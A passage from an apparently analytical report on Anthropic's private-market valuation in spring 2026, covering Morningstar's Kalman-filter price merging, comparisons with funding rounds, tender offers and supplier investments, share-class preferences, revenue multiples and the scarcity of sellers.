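|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplight MarketPrice | Rounds, trades, bids, asks, price events, comparable public companies | Every four hours | Smooths the available prices; publishes a standard error and the age of the newest data | Morningstar, SEDA |
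| Forge Price | Rounds, trades, bids, asks | Daily | Probably relies more on orders as trades age; gives no price if data are insufficient | Forge, Ng |
| NPM Price | Rounds, trades, bids, asks, 409A valuations, fund marks, market indicators | Each business day | No stated rule; appraisals and fund marks can fill gaps | Nasdaq Private Market |
| ZX Index Value | Trades, bids, asks | Daily in Morningstar's data; MSCI used weekly averages | Publishes a robustness score | Morningstar, MSCI |

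### How Morningstar merges two prices

Morningstar combines the daily prices from Caplight and Zanbato into one price with a Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track moving objects from imprecise measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate of the price, *x*, and a variance, *P*, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Each day it predicts the price, then corrects the prediction with the new data.

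Morningstar assumes that the price follows a random walk, which means that it is as likely to go up as down from one day to the next. The best prediction for today is therefore yesterday's estimate. The uncertainty grows by *Q*, the variance of a typical daily price change:

**Predicted price: x′ = x**

**Predicted variance: P′ = P + Q**

The filter then compares the prediction with the two new prices, *z*. The update equations are:

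**Gain: K = P′Hᵀ (HP′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹**

**Updated price: x_new = x′ + K (z − Hx′)**

**Updated variance: P_new = (1 − KH) P′**

*H* is a column of two ones because both vendors measure the same price. *R* contains the variance of each vendor's errors. The gain *K* has one number per vendor, which determines how much that vendor's price shifts the estimate away from the prediction.

Suppose yesterday's estimate was $450 with a variance of 64, and *Q* is 36. Today's prediction is $450 with a variance of 100. Vendor A has a price of $468 and an error variance of 100. Vendor B has a price of $495 but is less steady, with an error variance of 400. If their errors are independent, the gain works out at 4/9 for A and 1/9 for B:

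**x_new = $450 + 4/9 × ($468 − $450) + 1/9 × ($495 − $450)**

**= $450 + $8 + $5 = $463**

The new variance is (1 − 5/9) × 100, or about 44, so the estimate has become more certain. But the merged price of $463 is lower than both vendors' prices because the prediction, which is based on yesterday's lower price, still has a weight of 4/9. If the true price rose by $10 every day, both vendors matched it exactly and the gains stayed the same, the merged price would eventually stay $8 below it.

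Morningstar reduces this lag by recalculating *Q* every day from recent price changes, with the most weight on the last few days. When prices move quickly, *Q* rises and the prediction becomes less certain, so the filter gives new data more weight. But the filter cannot remove any lag already in the vendors' prices.

The rules include a six-day example with made-up prices. One vendor's price rises steadily from $100 to $105, the other's moves unevenly from $102 to $110, and the merged price ends at $105.50. The example omits the gains, but one can be calculated from the day 2 figures. The steadier vendor's price that day equals the prediction of $101, so it doesn't change the estimate. The other vendor's price is $3 above the prediction and raises the estimate by 50 cents, so its gain is one sixth.

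### Which vendor gets more weight?

Morningstar starts by treating Caplight and Zanbato as equally good and then gives more weight to whichever has been more stable. To measure stability, it uses a Fourier transform to separate each vendor's daily percentage changes into slow and fast fluctuations, then adds up the strength of those within a chosen range of frequencies. The vendor with the lower total gets a smaller error variance in *R*, and so a larger gain.

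This rule gives more weight to steadier prices, which are not necessarily more accurate. A price can be steady because it is right, because the vendor has smoothed it heavily, or because the vendor has no new data. In the worked update above, vendor A got four times the gain of vendor B because its price fluctuated less. If the error variances were swapped, the merged price would be $472 instead of $463. During a rally, the rule could favour the vendor whose price was slower to rise.

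When a vendor has no price for a day, Morningstar draws a straight line between the prices before and after the gap. This works only for past dates, since the current day has no later price. Morningstar fills the remaining gaps with the other vendor's price or with an average. If it copies the other vendor's price, the filter counts one number as two observations, which makes the variance too low.

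Morningstar also has an older model that doesn't use secondary trades. It starts from the last funding round and adjusts for deals in similar private companies and for changes in public share prices (Morningstar, 2022). The model multiplies the last round's influence by e^(−t/252), where *t* is the number of trading days since the round. On April 14, about 41 trading days after Anthropic's Series G announcement, that factor was 0.85. Its estimate would have stayed much closer to $380 billion than to $688 billion unless comparable companies had also risen sharply. Morningstar designed the model for indexes and advises caution in using it to value individual companies.

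### Limits and tests of the estimates

Morningstar's newer method has limits, several of which apply to any of these prices. Caplight's and Zanbato's prices don't account for liquidation preferences, so preferred and common shares get the same value. Company restrictions on transfers and gaps between bids and asks can make the published price differ from what a buyer would pay. Venture fund managers may have non-public information and report different values. The method also assumes that both vendors' data are reasonably accurate and that someone has corrected any large errors beforehand.

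Morningstar says its method excludes company-sponsored funding rounds, but it lists funding rounds among Caplight's inputs. Both statements can be true if Morningstar means only that it does not add round prices itself. Round prices still affect the merged figure through Caplight.

A good test of these methods would compare the estimate from the day before a trade with the price the buyer paid. Over many trades, this would show the typical error and whether the estimates are too low in rising markets. No such test appears to have been published for any of the four platforms or for Morningstar's merged price. The standard error in Caplight's feed is not a substitute for such a test, because it comes from Caplight itself.

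The closest substitute is to compare secondary prices with other valuations. MSCI's *Uncovering Value in Venture-Capital Growth Markets* (2023) compares Zanbato's weekly prices for 295 companies from January 2020 to June 2023 with the price in each company's latest funding round. In early May 2021, half of the companies traded more than 48% above their last-round price. By June 2023, the median company traded 50% below it. The paper also compares Zanbato's prices with the values that venture funds reported for 220 companies. For half of these companies, Zanbato's price was more than 20% above the funds' value in August 2021. In March 2023, it was more than 20% below the funds' value for half of them.

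These results show that secondary prices can change while valuations from funding rounds and fund reports stay the same. The researchers compared Zanbato's prices only with figures that were older or slower to change, so the results cannot establish whether those prices were correct. Zanbato also supplied the data, and one of its executives advised on the work.

In the study, the typical company's secondary price was still close to the round price two months after a funding round, whichever year the round took place. By contrast, Caplight's estimate for Anthropic two months after Series G was about 81% above the round price. Either demand for Anthropic had grown exceptionally fast or the estimate was too high, and the method alone is not enough to tell which.

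## How did the quotes compare with the February round, the staff share sale and the $800 billion offers?

Caplight's $688 billion figure was 81% above the $380 billion post-money valuation of Anthropic's February round and 14% below the $800 billion that investors were reportedly offering for new shares that week. Anthropic's staff had just sold shares in a tender offer at a $350 billion valuation, and within ten days Amazon and Google had agreed to invest at the same valuation. Much of the difference is due to when buyers and sellers agreed on a price and which buyers Anthropic was willing to deal with.

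### The February round

The 81% figure compares a mid-April estimate with a price that was about ten weeks old. Anthropic was discussing a $350 billion pre-money valuation with investors by February 4, according to Bloomberg Law, and kept that valuation when it announced the Series G round on February 12.

Most of the gap between the Series G price and Caplight's April figure opened after mid-January, when Caplight's valuation was about $393 billion, or 12% above $350 billion. If it had stayed 12% above the Series G price, the April figure would have been about $427 billion. The actual figure was $261 billion higher because the valuation rose after January. Series G investors paid a little less than the secondary market's estimate at the time, but their discount was smaller than the April figures suggest.

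The fair comparison for $688 billion is the post-money valuation, because by April Anthropic had received the $30 billion from the round and there were more shares. Using the pre-money $350 billion overstates the rise, at 97%.

### The staff tender offer

Anthropic planned its tender offer alongside the Series G round and at the same pre-money valuation. Smalera puts the offer at $6 billion, slightly more than PitchBook's $5.5 billion. Neither gives a price per share. $6 billion would have bought about 23 million shares, or 1.6% of the company, if staff could sell at the main Series G price of $259.14.

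The sale was over by April 9, when Singh (2026) summarized a Bloomberg report on the result in *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*. Some investors got fewer shares than they had planned to buy because current and former employees wanted to keep theirs until the stock market listing. Smalera's account also suggests that the sale ended in the first days of April, since he writes that it closed days before Anthropic disclosed run-rate revenue of more than $30 billion. The news of the $800 billion offers, he writes, came a week after that. Neither writer gives the number of shares the staff sold.

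Around April 1, bids on Next Round and Augment were worth about $409 a share, which gave staff good reason not to sell at the tender price of $259.14. An employee who sold 1,000 shares in the tender would have received about $150,000 less than those bids implied. But Anthropic generally had to approve transfers of its shares, so most employees could not freely accept the higher bids. Their main options were to sell in the tender or wait for a listing, which Anthropic had discussed for as soon as October. Those who waited risked a fall in the price before they could sell.

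The shortage of sellers is good evidence that $350 billion was too low by April, since buyers would have filled their orders at a price that balanced supply and demand. But the shortage doesn't show how far below that price $350 billion was. Employees who expected a $700 billion valuation at the listing might also have refused to sell at $450 billion.

### Was the tender price a market price?

Smalera argues that companies, rather than a market, set tender prices. The company decides who may buy and sell. The main buyers usually own large stakes already, so they have an interest in the valuation as well as in the shares on offer. Outsiders can't make competing bids, and nobody can bet that the price will fall.

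Smalera compares tenders to continuation funds in private equity, in which an investment firm moves a company from one of its funds to a new one it also manages, at a price the firm arranges itself. He lists tenders at Stripe, OpenAI and SpaceX in which, he says, the buyers were largely existing investors. Anthropic's tender and its Series G round also shared some investors.

Smalera concedes that cash changes hands in a tender and that the buyers are experienced investors with no reason to overpay. But he argues that a shareholder who thinks the price is wrong can't accept a better bid, because the company has not let anyone make one.

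Timing explains the low price of Anthropic's staff share sale better than the exclusion of outsiders does. Anthropic set the price when Caplight's estimate was only 12% higher, then left it unchanged for two months while the market rose. Smalera is right that the sale was closed to outsiders, but he says the parties who negotiate a tender price all benefit from a higher valuation, which would make the price too high, and Anthropic's was too low. He also says that Stripe's $159 billion tender was roughly in line with quotes on Forge and Hiive and that this is the more typical case.

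He also overstates what employees gained by holding on. He writes that they were up "roughly three-fold in thirty days", comparing the $350 billion pre-money valuation with the $1 trillion figure from Forge. Per share, the rise from $259 to $682 is 2.6-fold, or 1.8-fold using Caplight's mid-April figure.

Augment has a stake in this argument because it runs a market that competes with company tenders for sellers. In early June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* also disclosed that the firm or its affiliates held a position in Anthropic. If they already held it when Smalera's article came out in May, Augment stood to gain from readers believing the higher valuation.

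### The $800 billion offers

Business Insider and Bloomberg both reported the offers on April 14 but described them differently. Business Insider wrote that venture capital firms had offered valuations as high as $800 billion, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard. Bloomberg's *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*, by Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues, described several offers at about $800 billion or higher, which makes that figure closer to a minimum than a maximum. Bloomberg did not name the investors or say how much they wanted to invest.

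Bloomberg also did not specify whether the $800 billion was pre-money or post-money. It compared the figure with February's pre-money valuation, which hints at pre-money but does not settle the matter. The difference depends on the size of the round. Suppose investors had wanted to put in $30 billion, as in February:

**If pre-money: $800 billion ÷ 1.466 billion shares = $546 a share**

**If post-money: ($800 billion − $30 billion) ÷ 1.466 billion shares = $525 a share**

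Caplight's estimate of $469 is 14% below the higher price and 11% below the lower one, so the offers were above it on either reading. A larger round would widen the difference between the two readings.

Anthropic declined these offers at first. Business Insider noted that sought-after startups often get unsolicited offers and reject them, according to The American Bazaar. One of Bloomberg's sources said Anthropic had not ruled out raising money in the coming months, though it might not accept the investors' terms or reach a valuation of $800 billion.

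Two weeks later, Anthropic had begun to consider offers at valuations above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (April 29, 2026). Its deliberations were at a very early stage, and it had not accepted any offer. If the $900 billion was a pre-money valuation, it equaled about $614 a share.

### Why a large offer differs from a small resale

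An investor who wants to put billions of dollars into Anthropic can't easily buy that much stock from employees. The average transaction in Caplight's data was $2.5 million, so investing $5 billion would take 2,000 purchases of that size, and so much buying would push up the price. A large investor may therefore pay more per share to buy one large block from the company.

New shares are usually worth more to the buyer as well. They are normally preferred stock, the buyer appears on the capitalization table, and there is no SPV manager to pay. A company raising money tends to show investors its accounts, while someone buying from a former employee may have only press reports. But a large investor can bargain harder and loses more if the price turns out to be wrong.

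On balance, an offer for new shares should be somewhat higher than the price of a small resale. The $800 billion offers were 16% above Caplight's estimate of $688 billion, so they are consistent with that estimate and don't suggest it was too high. They fit poorly with the highest secondary quotes. The $1.05 trillion bid that Leimgruber reported on April 23 was well above what large investors had reportedly offered Anthropic nine days earlier, and above the $900 billion mark that Bloomberg reported six days later.

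Unequal access to Anthropic may explain the difference in price. Investors Anthropic would not deal with had to compete for the few shares that holders were willing to sell, and might pay more than a venture firm that could negotiate with the company. High bids for a few shares can exist alongside lower offers for large blocks when most bidders can't switch from one to the other.

None of these offers had led to a sale by the end of April. An investor can propose $800 billion early in a negotiation and lower it after seeing the accounts, or mention a high figure to get a meeting. The offers are therefore weaker evidence of demand than a completed round.

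### Amazon's and Google's April investments

While it was resisting offers at $800 billion, Anthropic took money from two of its suppliers at less than half that valuation. One of them, Amazon, invested $5 billion immediately and may add up to $20 billion later. Anthropic announced that it had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity.

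The announcement did not give a valuation. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was $350 billion before the new money. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon investing up to $25 billion more in Anthropic* gives $380 billion, citing CNBC. Both figures could describe the same deal, since they differ only by the amount raised in the Series G.

Google's investment, announced on April 24, had a similar structure. The first $10 billion was in cash at the February pre-money valuation, and another $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law. Quartz (2026) reported that Google Cloud also agreed to supply five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years.

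If both companies paid $259.14 a share, Google's $10 billion bought about 38.6 million shares, which were worth $18.1 billion at Caplight's price. Amazon's $5 billion bought 19.3 million shares worth $9.1 billion. The other shareholders bore the cost of this discount through dilution, since at $469 a share Anthropic could have raised the same $15 billion with about 26 million fewer shares, or 1.7% of the company.

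The share price in Google's deal was more likely $259.14 than $239, because Bloomberg's description of the deal ties the $350 billion valuation to the February round. The $239 figure comes from dividing a $350 billion pre-money valuation by the February share count, which already includes the Series G shares.

### Why did Amazon and Google pay so little?

Bloomberg Law took Amazon's price as a sign that it had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. The most likely reason is that Amazon and Google could supply computing capacity, which venture firms could not. When it announced the Amazon deal, Anthropic acknowledged that growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours and promised substantial new capacity within three months. The low share price may have been part of what Anthropic paid for that capacity. Anthropic did not give this reason. It is an inference from the terms,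 and it is plausible because Amazon's paper gain of about $4.1 billion is only 4% of the $100 billion that Anthropic agreed to spend.

Old agreements may also have played a part. Both companies had been investing in Anthropic since 2023, and either could have had rights or unfinished negotiations from before the price rose.

The contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 in October confirm that its suppliers' investments are tied to their sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes funding from Google that depends on revenue targets and funding from Amazon that depends on computing capacity. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed in March to accept notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, the capacity figures and several of the prices at which investments convert into shares, so outsiders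 can't work out the full price each supplier paid.

The contracts also limit how much these investors can own. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to Rijo, and Fortune (2026) reports a 15% cap for Google, which held roughly 14%. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which could justify a small discount, but not the 45% discount from $469 to $259. Under the share structure in Anthropic's S-1, non-voting Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer.

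Quartz applies the $350 billion valuation to Google's whole $40 billion investment, while Bloomberg applies it only to the first $10 billion. If Quartz is right, Google could invest the remaining $30 billion at February's price whenever Anthropic met its targets. The shares bought with that $30 billion would have been worth about $54 billion at Caplight's valuation.

Amazon and Google invested money, which the venture firms had not done. But both deals included more than shares, so the price they paid is a poor guide to what an Anthropic share was worth in April.

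The table below compares Caplight's estimate with each of these prices. Figures in italics are conversions that assume that the tender and the two suppliers' investments used the Series G share price and that the $900 billion was pre-money.

| Deal or offer | Date | Valuation | Price per share | Caplight's $469 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series G | February 12 | $380 billion post-money | $259.14 | 81% higher |
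| Staff tender offer | Completed by April 9 | $350 billion pre-money | *$259* | 81% higher |
| Investors' offers | April 14 | About $800 billion | *$525 to $546* | 11% to 14% lower |
| Amazon's investment | April 21 | $350 billion pre-money | *$259* | 81% higher |
| Google's investment | April 24 | $350 billion pre-money | *$259* | 81% higher |
| Offers under consideration | April 29 | Over $900 billion | *Over $614* | At least 24% lower |

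### Amazon's accounts

The February price also appeared in Amazon's accounts at the end of April. Amazon reported pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on Anthropic for the first quarter. It told Fortune (2026) that the gains came from the Series G round and from the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) adds that this preferred stock has no voting rights.

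The Miami Herald reported that Amazon valued its holding at $74.2 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in preferred stock. If both had risen in line with Caplight's estimate, the holding would have been worth about $134 billion.

Amazon seems to have valued its notes as if they were already shares at the Series G price of $259.14. Forge Global lists two classes of stock that Anthropic issued in May at $20.93 and $50.48 a share, far below that round's main price. These shares are probably Amazon's notes after conversion. The two classes total 163.4 million shares, which would be worth $42.3 billion at $259.14 each, almost exactly what Amazon reported for its notes.

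Amazon's April 30 accounts reflected the February round, so they were not new evidence for a $380 billion valuation.

### How much did the share class matter?

The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev argue in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) that post-money valuations usually overstate what a company is worth. Common stock and older preferred stock often have weaker rights than the newest preferred shares, so pricing them all the same inflates the total. When the researchers valued each share class separately at 135 US startups with reported valuations above $1 billion, the reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value.

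Some of those startups had given their newest investors strong protections, such as a guaranteed return in an IPO or the right to be paid before all other shareholders. The terms Forge lists for Anthropic are much milder. Every class of preferred stock has the same 1.0x non-participating preference as Series G and the same priority in a payout. The stock also carries a 6% dividend, but it is non-cumulative, so missed dividends do not add to what investors can claim.

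Forge's list shows that Anthropic had raised about $53.1 billion from preferred stock by the end of the Series G round. With a 1.0x preference, preferred stockholders could claim at most that amount ahead of common stockholders. That is 14% of $380 billion and 8% of $688 billion.

The next table shows how much shareholders would receive per share if somebody bought the whole company, assuming 1.466 billion shares and no debts. Holders of each class of preferred stock take their liquidation preference or convert to common stock, whichever pays more.

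| Sale price of the company | Series G share | Common share | Equal split among all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $688 billion | $469 | $469 | $469 |
| $380 billion | $259 | $259 | $259 |
| $190 billion | $259 | $117 | $130 |
| $95 billion | $259 | $41 | $65 |

At $380 billion or more, the preference makes no difference. At $190 billion, Series F and Series G investors get their money back, and a common share receives 10% less than in an equal split. At $95 billion, it receives 37% less.

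How much more a Series G share is worth depends on the chance of such a bad outcome. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Anthropic sells for $190 billion and a four-in-five chance that it sells for $812.5 billion, or $554 a share. The average is $688 billion. Ignoring the time until the sale, the two kinds of share are worth:

**Common: 0.2 × $117 + 0.8 × $554 = $467**

**Series G: 0.2 × $259 + 0.8 × $554 = $495**

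The Series G share is worth 6% more. If the bad outcome is $95 billion and the average stays at $688 billion, it is worth 9% more. Applying the $495 price to every share, a practice Gornall and Strebulaev criticize, would value the company at $726 billion, about 5% too much.

These probabilities are invented, but even pessimistic ones give a difference much smaller than the 81% between Caplight's estimate and the Series G price. If Caplight's data came mostly from employees' common stock, the share class should also have lowered its estimate, but the estimate was higher than the Series G price, which was for preferred stock.

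Forge's list does not cover every right that investors can negotiate. A guaranteed return in a listing, for example, would make the preferred stock more valuable. But preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public, which ends the preference. With a listing possible as early as October, buyers in April had little reason to pay much for protection that might last six months.

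### 409A valuations

A 409A valuation, named after a section of the US tax code, is the appraisal companies use to price staff stock options. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is below the stock's fair value on the day of the grant, the employee can face an early tax bill. US companies therefore hire an independent appraiser to estimate the value, and the board adopts the result. Companies renew the valuation every year, or sooner after an important event such as a new funding round.

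According to Smalera, appraisers look at the price of the latest round, comparable public companies, cash flow forecasts and recent transactions in the company's shares. They typically leave out anonymous secondary trades, because these are small and often restricted, and the buyers have little information. Appraisers usually value common stock below preferred stock, because it lacks the preference and is hard to sell.

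An appraisal made soon after the Series G round could therefore have been far below Caplight's $688 billion even if the appraiser made no mistake. A low appraisal also benefits employees, because it lets them buy their shares for less.

Smalera points out that a funding round, a tender and a 409A valuation are close to being a single estimate, though they can look like three independent ones. Anthropic's tender used the round's price, and a 409A valuation relies heavily on the latest round, so agreement between them adds very little evidence that the price is right.

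He also calls 409A valuations irrelevant to what the shares are really worth. But they can still affect secondary-market prices, because traders may look at the NPM Price, which includes them, when deciding what to bid.

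## Why did prices rise so fast, and why did the platforms disagree?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than doubled in the eight weeks after the February round, which is enough to explain Caplight's $688 billion valuation but not a valuation of $1 trillion. Buyers at $1 trillion were also paying more for each dollar of revenue, at a time when almost nobody wanted to sell. The two figures differ partly because Caplight's is a calculated estimate, while the $1 trillion figure comes from a remark by Forge's chief executive, not from Forge's own calculated price.

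### Revenue growth

On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It had reported $14 billion with its Series G round in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* gives figures of about $1 billion for the end of 2024 and $19 billion to $20 billion for March. Growth was therefore speeding up, with at least $10 billion of the increase coming between March and April 6.

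Large customers accounted for part of Anthropic's revenue growth. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with the company rose from 500 to over 1,000 in less than two months. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. The Next Web names Mythos and the revenue growth as the two things that had changed since February.

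The revenue announcement made earlier bids look low. Around April 1, bidders valued Anthropic at about $600 billion. That was roughly 31 times revenue based on the March figure, and 20 times based on the figure announced a week later.

### Were the April quotes more expensive?

Investors often compare fast-growing companies by dividing valuation by revenue. The result is called a revenue multiple.

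| Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple | Compared with Series G |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (Series G, February) | $14 billion | 27.1 | |
| $688 billion (Caplight, April 14) | $30 billion | 22.9 | 16% lower |
| $800 billion (investors' offers, April 14) | $30 billion | 26.7 | 2% lower |
| $1 trillion (Forge's chief executive, April 23) | $30 billion | 33.3 | 23% higher |

By this measure, Caplight's valuation was cheaper than the February round and the venture firms' offers cost about the same. Only the $1 trillion figure was clearly more expensive. The February multiple gives the dividing line:

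**$380 billion ÷ $14 billion × $30 billion = $814 billion**

Revenue growth at an unchanged multiple would thus account for $434 billion of the $620 billion rise from $380 billion to $1 trillion. The other $186 billion reflects a higher multiple.

Even that may overstate the increase, because revenue kept growing after April 6. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its run-rate revenue crossed $47 billion in May. If revenue grew steadily between those dates, it was $35 billion to $41 billion on April 23, depending on when in May it crossed $47 billion, and $1 trillion was 25 to 29 times revenue. Most secondary buyers could not have known this in April, though some may have guessed it.

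### How much growth had investors already expected?

Applying the February multiple to April revenue assumes that Series G investors expected no growth in between. In fact they paid 27 times revenue because they expected a lot of it. Anthropic told them in February that run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, the figure 53 days later would have been:

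**$14 billion × 10^(53/365) = $19.6 billion**

The actual figure was 53% higher. If this surprise were the only reason for the price to rise, the valuation would have risen 53% from its Series G level, to about $583 billion. Caplight's estimate was 18% above that.

This test is probably too strict. Tenfold growth gets harder as a company gets bigger, so most investors probably didn't count on another year of it, and a surprise of this size would also lead them to expect more growth later. An investor who thought the February price was right could therefore reasonably value the company at $583 billion to $814 billion based on the revenue news. Caplight's figure is near the middle of that range, while the late April quotes are all above it.

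### Doubts about the revenue figure

Run-rate revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, as Willison explains, so $30 billion corresponds to about $2.5 billion in one month. An unusual month can distort the measure. Willison cites an anonymous account in Axios of a company that spent $500 million in a month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by 12, that bill would add $6 billion to run-rate revenue, a fifth of the April figure. Garfinkle (2026), in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’*, calls the measure "definitionally dicey".

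The technology critic Ed Zitron doubted the $30 billion figure. Willison replies that Anthropic published its revenue figures when it raised money, that lying to those investors would be securities fraud, and that the S-1 would expose any lie. The fundraising argument fits the February and May figures better than the April one, which appeared in an announcement about computing capacity. But Anthropic was already preparing to go public, so the S-1 was a check on all three.

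The multiple also ignores costs, which is a bigger weakness. Two companies with $30 billion of revenue can be worth very different amounts if one spends $40 billion to earn it. In April, outsiders didn't have the accounts they needed to work out Anthropic's profit or loss.

### Many buyers and few sellers

Anderson of Rainmaker Securities said "There are almost no sellers", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic nears $1 trillion valuation as secondary market demand surges* (2026). Bradley Horowitz, a partner at the venture firm Wisdom Ventures, was getting daily offers for the firm's stake and turning them down. Anderson attributed some of the demand to fear of missing out. He said that for some venture firms and family offices, being able to call themselves Anthropic investors mattered almost more than the return.

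Anderson brokers these trades for a living, so he has an incentive to tell buyers to hurry, but the platforms' data support what he says. Forge's *Companies with highest investor demand so far this year* lists Anthropic among ten companies with some of the highest demand, and reports that bids across Forge's whole marketplace far exceeded asks. According to Smalera, Anthropic became the first company to displace SpaceX as the most active name on Augment.

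In September, Caplight's chief executive, Javier Avalos, said that Anthropic had been the most sought-after company on the secondary market for about a year, and that he had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in its shares since the start of April (Garfinkle, 2026, *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*). In the same article, the broker Christine Healey put demand at three to five times supply. Their September figures are only a rough guide to April.

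The market was also tiny compared with the company. Zheng and Wilkins report that Caplight tracked $4.7 billion of trades in a year across all companies, and that the top five companies made up 42% of that, or about $2 billion. If all $2 billion had gone into Anthropic at a $688 billion valuation, it would have bought about 0.3% of the company.

Potential supply was only slightly larger. PitchBook's model estimates that holders might sell $94.2 billion of shares with OpenAI and Anthropic included, and $60.6 billion without them. The difference of $33.6 billion is under 2% of the two companies' combined valuation in their latest rounds.

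### How a few eager buyers set the price

Suppose ten investors each want one block of shares. The most pessimistic would pay $300 a share, the next $350, and so on up to $750. On average, they value a share at $525.

If five blocks are for sale, the five most optimistic investors get them. The price has to be low enough for the fifth investor, who would pay up to $550, and too high for the sixth, who would pay up to $500. If only two blocks are for sale, the price ends up between $650 and $700, about $150 higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

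On a stock exchange, the pessimists could push the price back down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the three most pessimistic investors each borrowed a block and sold it, there would again be five blocks on the market and the price would return to between $500 and $550.

Short selling is hard in a private company because there is no regular supply of shares to borrow, the shares have to change hands at least twice, and the company can refuse a transfer. Somebody who thought in April that Anthropic was worth only $400 billion could do little except not buy. Smalera makes this point about tender offers, but it applies equally to shares sold through brokers.

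Platforms then multiply the resulting price by all 1.466 billion shares. In the example, with the same ten opinions, the valuation is about $770 billion when five blocks are for sale and about $990 billion when two are. Scarcity could therefore explain a difference as large as the $186 billion that revenue growth doesn't explain, although the example can't show that it did.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain the timing well. If Avalos is right that Anthropic had been the most sought-after company since about September 2025, demand was already strong in mid-January, when Caplight's valuation was only 12% above the price of the coming round. Short selling was no easier then. The difference by April was higher revenue, which gave buyers a reason to bid more and holders a reason to wait to sell. The staff tender probably added to the shortage, since investors who could not get all the shares they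 wanted there may have turned to brokers.

### OpenAI as a comparison

OpenAI was also a private AI company expected to list soon, and its shares traded on the same platforms, but demand for them weakened while demand for Anthropic's rose. The Next Web reported on April 23 that OpenAI was valued at about $880 billion on Forge, 3% above the $852 billion of its latest round. Caplight's data showed five sellers of OpenAI shares for every buyer in the first quarter, a reversal from the end of 2025. Anderson called interest in the company "tepid", with bids often below the latest round's valuation.

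Other estimates of OpenAI's value were below $880 billion. Augment's price for OpenAI fell 22% in the first quarter, from $881.57 to $687.68 a share, which Smalera converts to about $765 billion. In July, Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* gave a Caplight valuation of $933 billion, up 20% in three months, which implies about $778 billion in April. Tech Newsday states that OpenAI was trading below the valuation of its last funding round, but also gives the $880 billion figure, which was above it. Both can be true if the $880 billion was based on sellers' asking prices.

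Next Round's buyers had $2 billion ready for Anthropic shares around April 1, while Smalera mentions reports that about $600 million of OpenAI shares on sale had found no buyers.

Dave McClure, whose firm buys secondary shares, attributed the contrast to a run of bad news about OpenAI, including slower growth, departing executives and Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's recent fundraising may also have contributed. It had just sold $122 billion of new shares, about four times as much as Anthropic sold in its Series G, so many investors who wanted OpenAI stock could have bought it from the company. Anthropic was turning new money away, so investors who wanted its stock had to look for existing shareholders.

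OpenAI shares were also hard to short, and OpenAI also restricted transfers. These conditions can raise a price only when there are already more buyers than sellers. General enthusiasm for AI can't fully explain the rise in Anthropic's price either, since it should have helped both companies. The comparison with OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of revenue growth and scarcity, because Anthropic's revenue was growing faster and its shares were scarcer.

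OpenAI may have been more expensive than Anthropic relative to revenue. AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in AI History* puts OpenAI's run-rate revenue at $24 billion, which is consistent with the nearly $6 billion in first-quarter revenue reported in The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. A valuation of $880 billion is about 37 times OpenAI's run-rate revenue, compared with 33 times for Anthropic at $1 trillion.

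However, the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. According to AlgeriaTech, Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share, a difference of up to $8 billion. Without that $8 billion, Anthropic's revenue would be $22 billion, and a $1 trillion valuation would be 45 times that. The accounting matters much less when comparing Anthropic in April with Anthropic in February, if the proportion of sales through partners stayed about the same.

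### The case that the prices were justified

Those who defended the April prices mostly argued that February's $380 billion valuation was out of date. Smalera writes that it "arguably" lagged behind a company with $14 billion of revenue growing tenfold a year, and that this is why the secondary market moved ahead of it. He also quotes a simpler explanation, that buyers were betting Anthropic's valuation would catch up with OpenAI's.

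The Next Web called a valuation of 27 times revenue high by any conventional measure but "not obviously irrational" when revenue doubles every few months. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei wrote that he could find no company in any industry that had grown as quickly at Anthropic's size. The Next Web added that revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if Claude became the standard AI tool for a large part of office work.

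As a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic's growth eventually slows and investors then value it at ten times revenue. Someone who bought at a $1 trillion valuation would need Anthropic to reach $100 billion of revenue just to break even. If revenue grew tenfold a year from $30 billion, that would take a little over six months. If it only doubled each year, it would take about 21 months, and the buyer would have made nothing in that time.

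The main objection, according to the same article in The Next Web, is that no company has kept up growth like this for more than a few quarters. The article also points to Anthropic's enormous costs and to competitors who could force prices down. The $688 billion valuation left some room for such disappointments because it implied a lower multiple than in February. Buyers at more than $1 trillion needed the growth to continue. Some of them may have been right to expect it, but Anderson's description of buyers who cared little about price suggests that not all of them had worked out whether the price was justified.

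### Why Caplight and Forge were $312 billion apart

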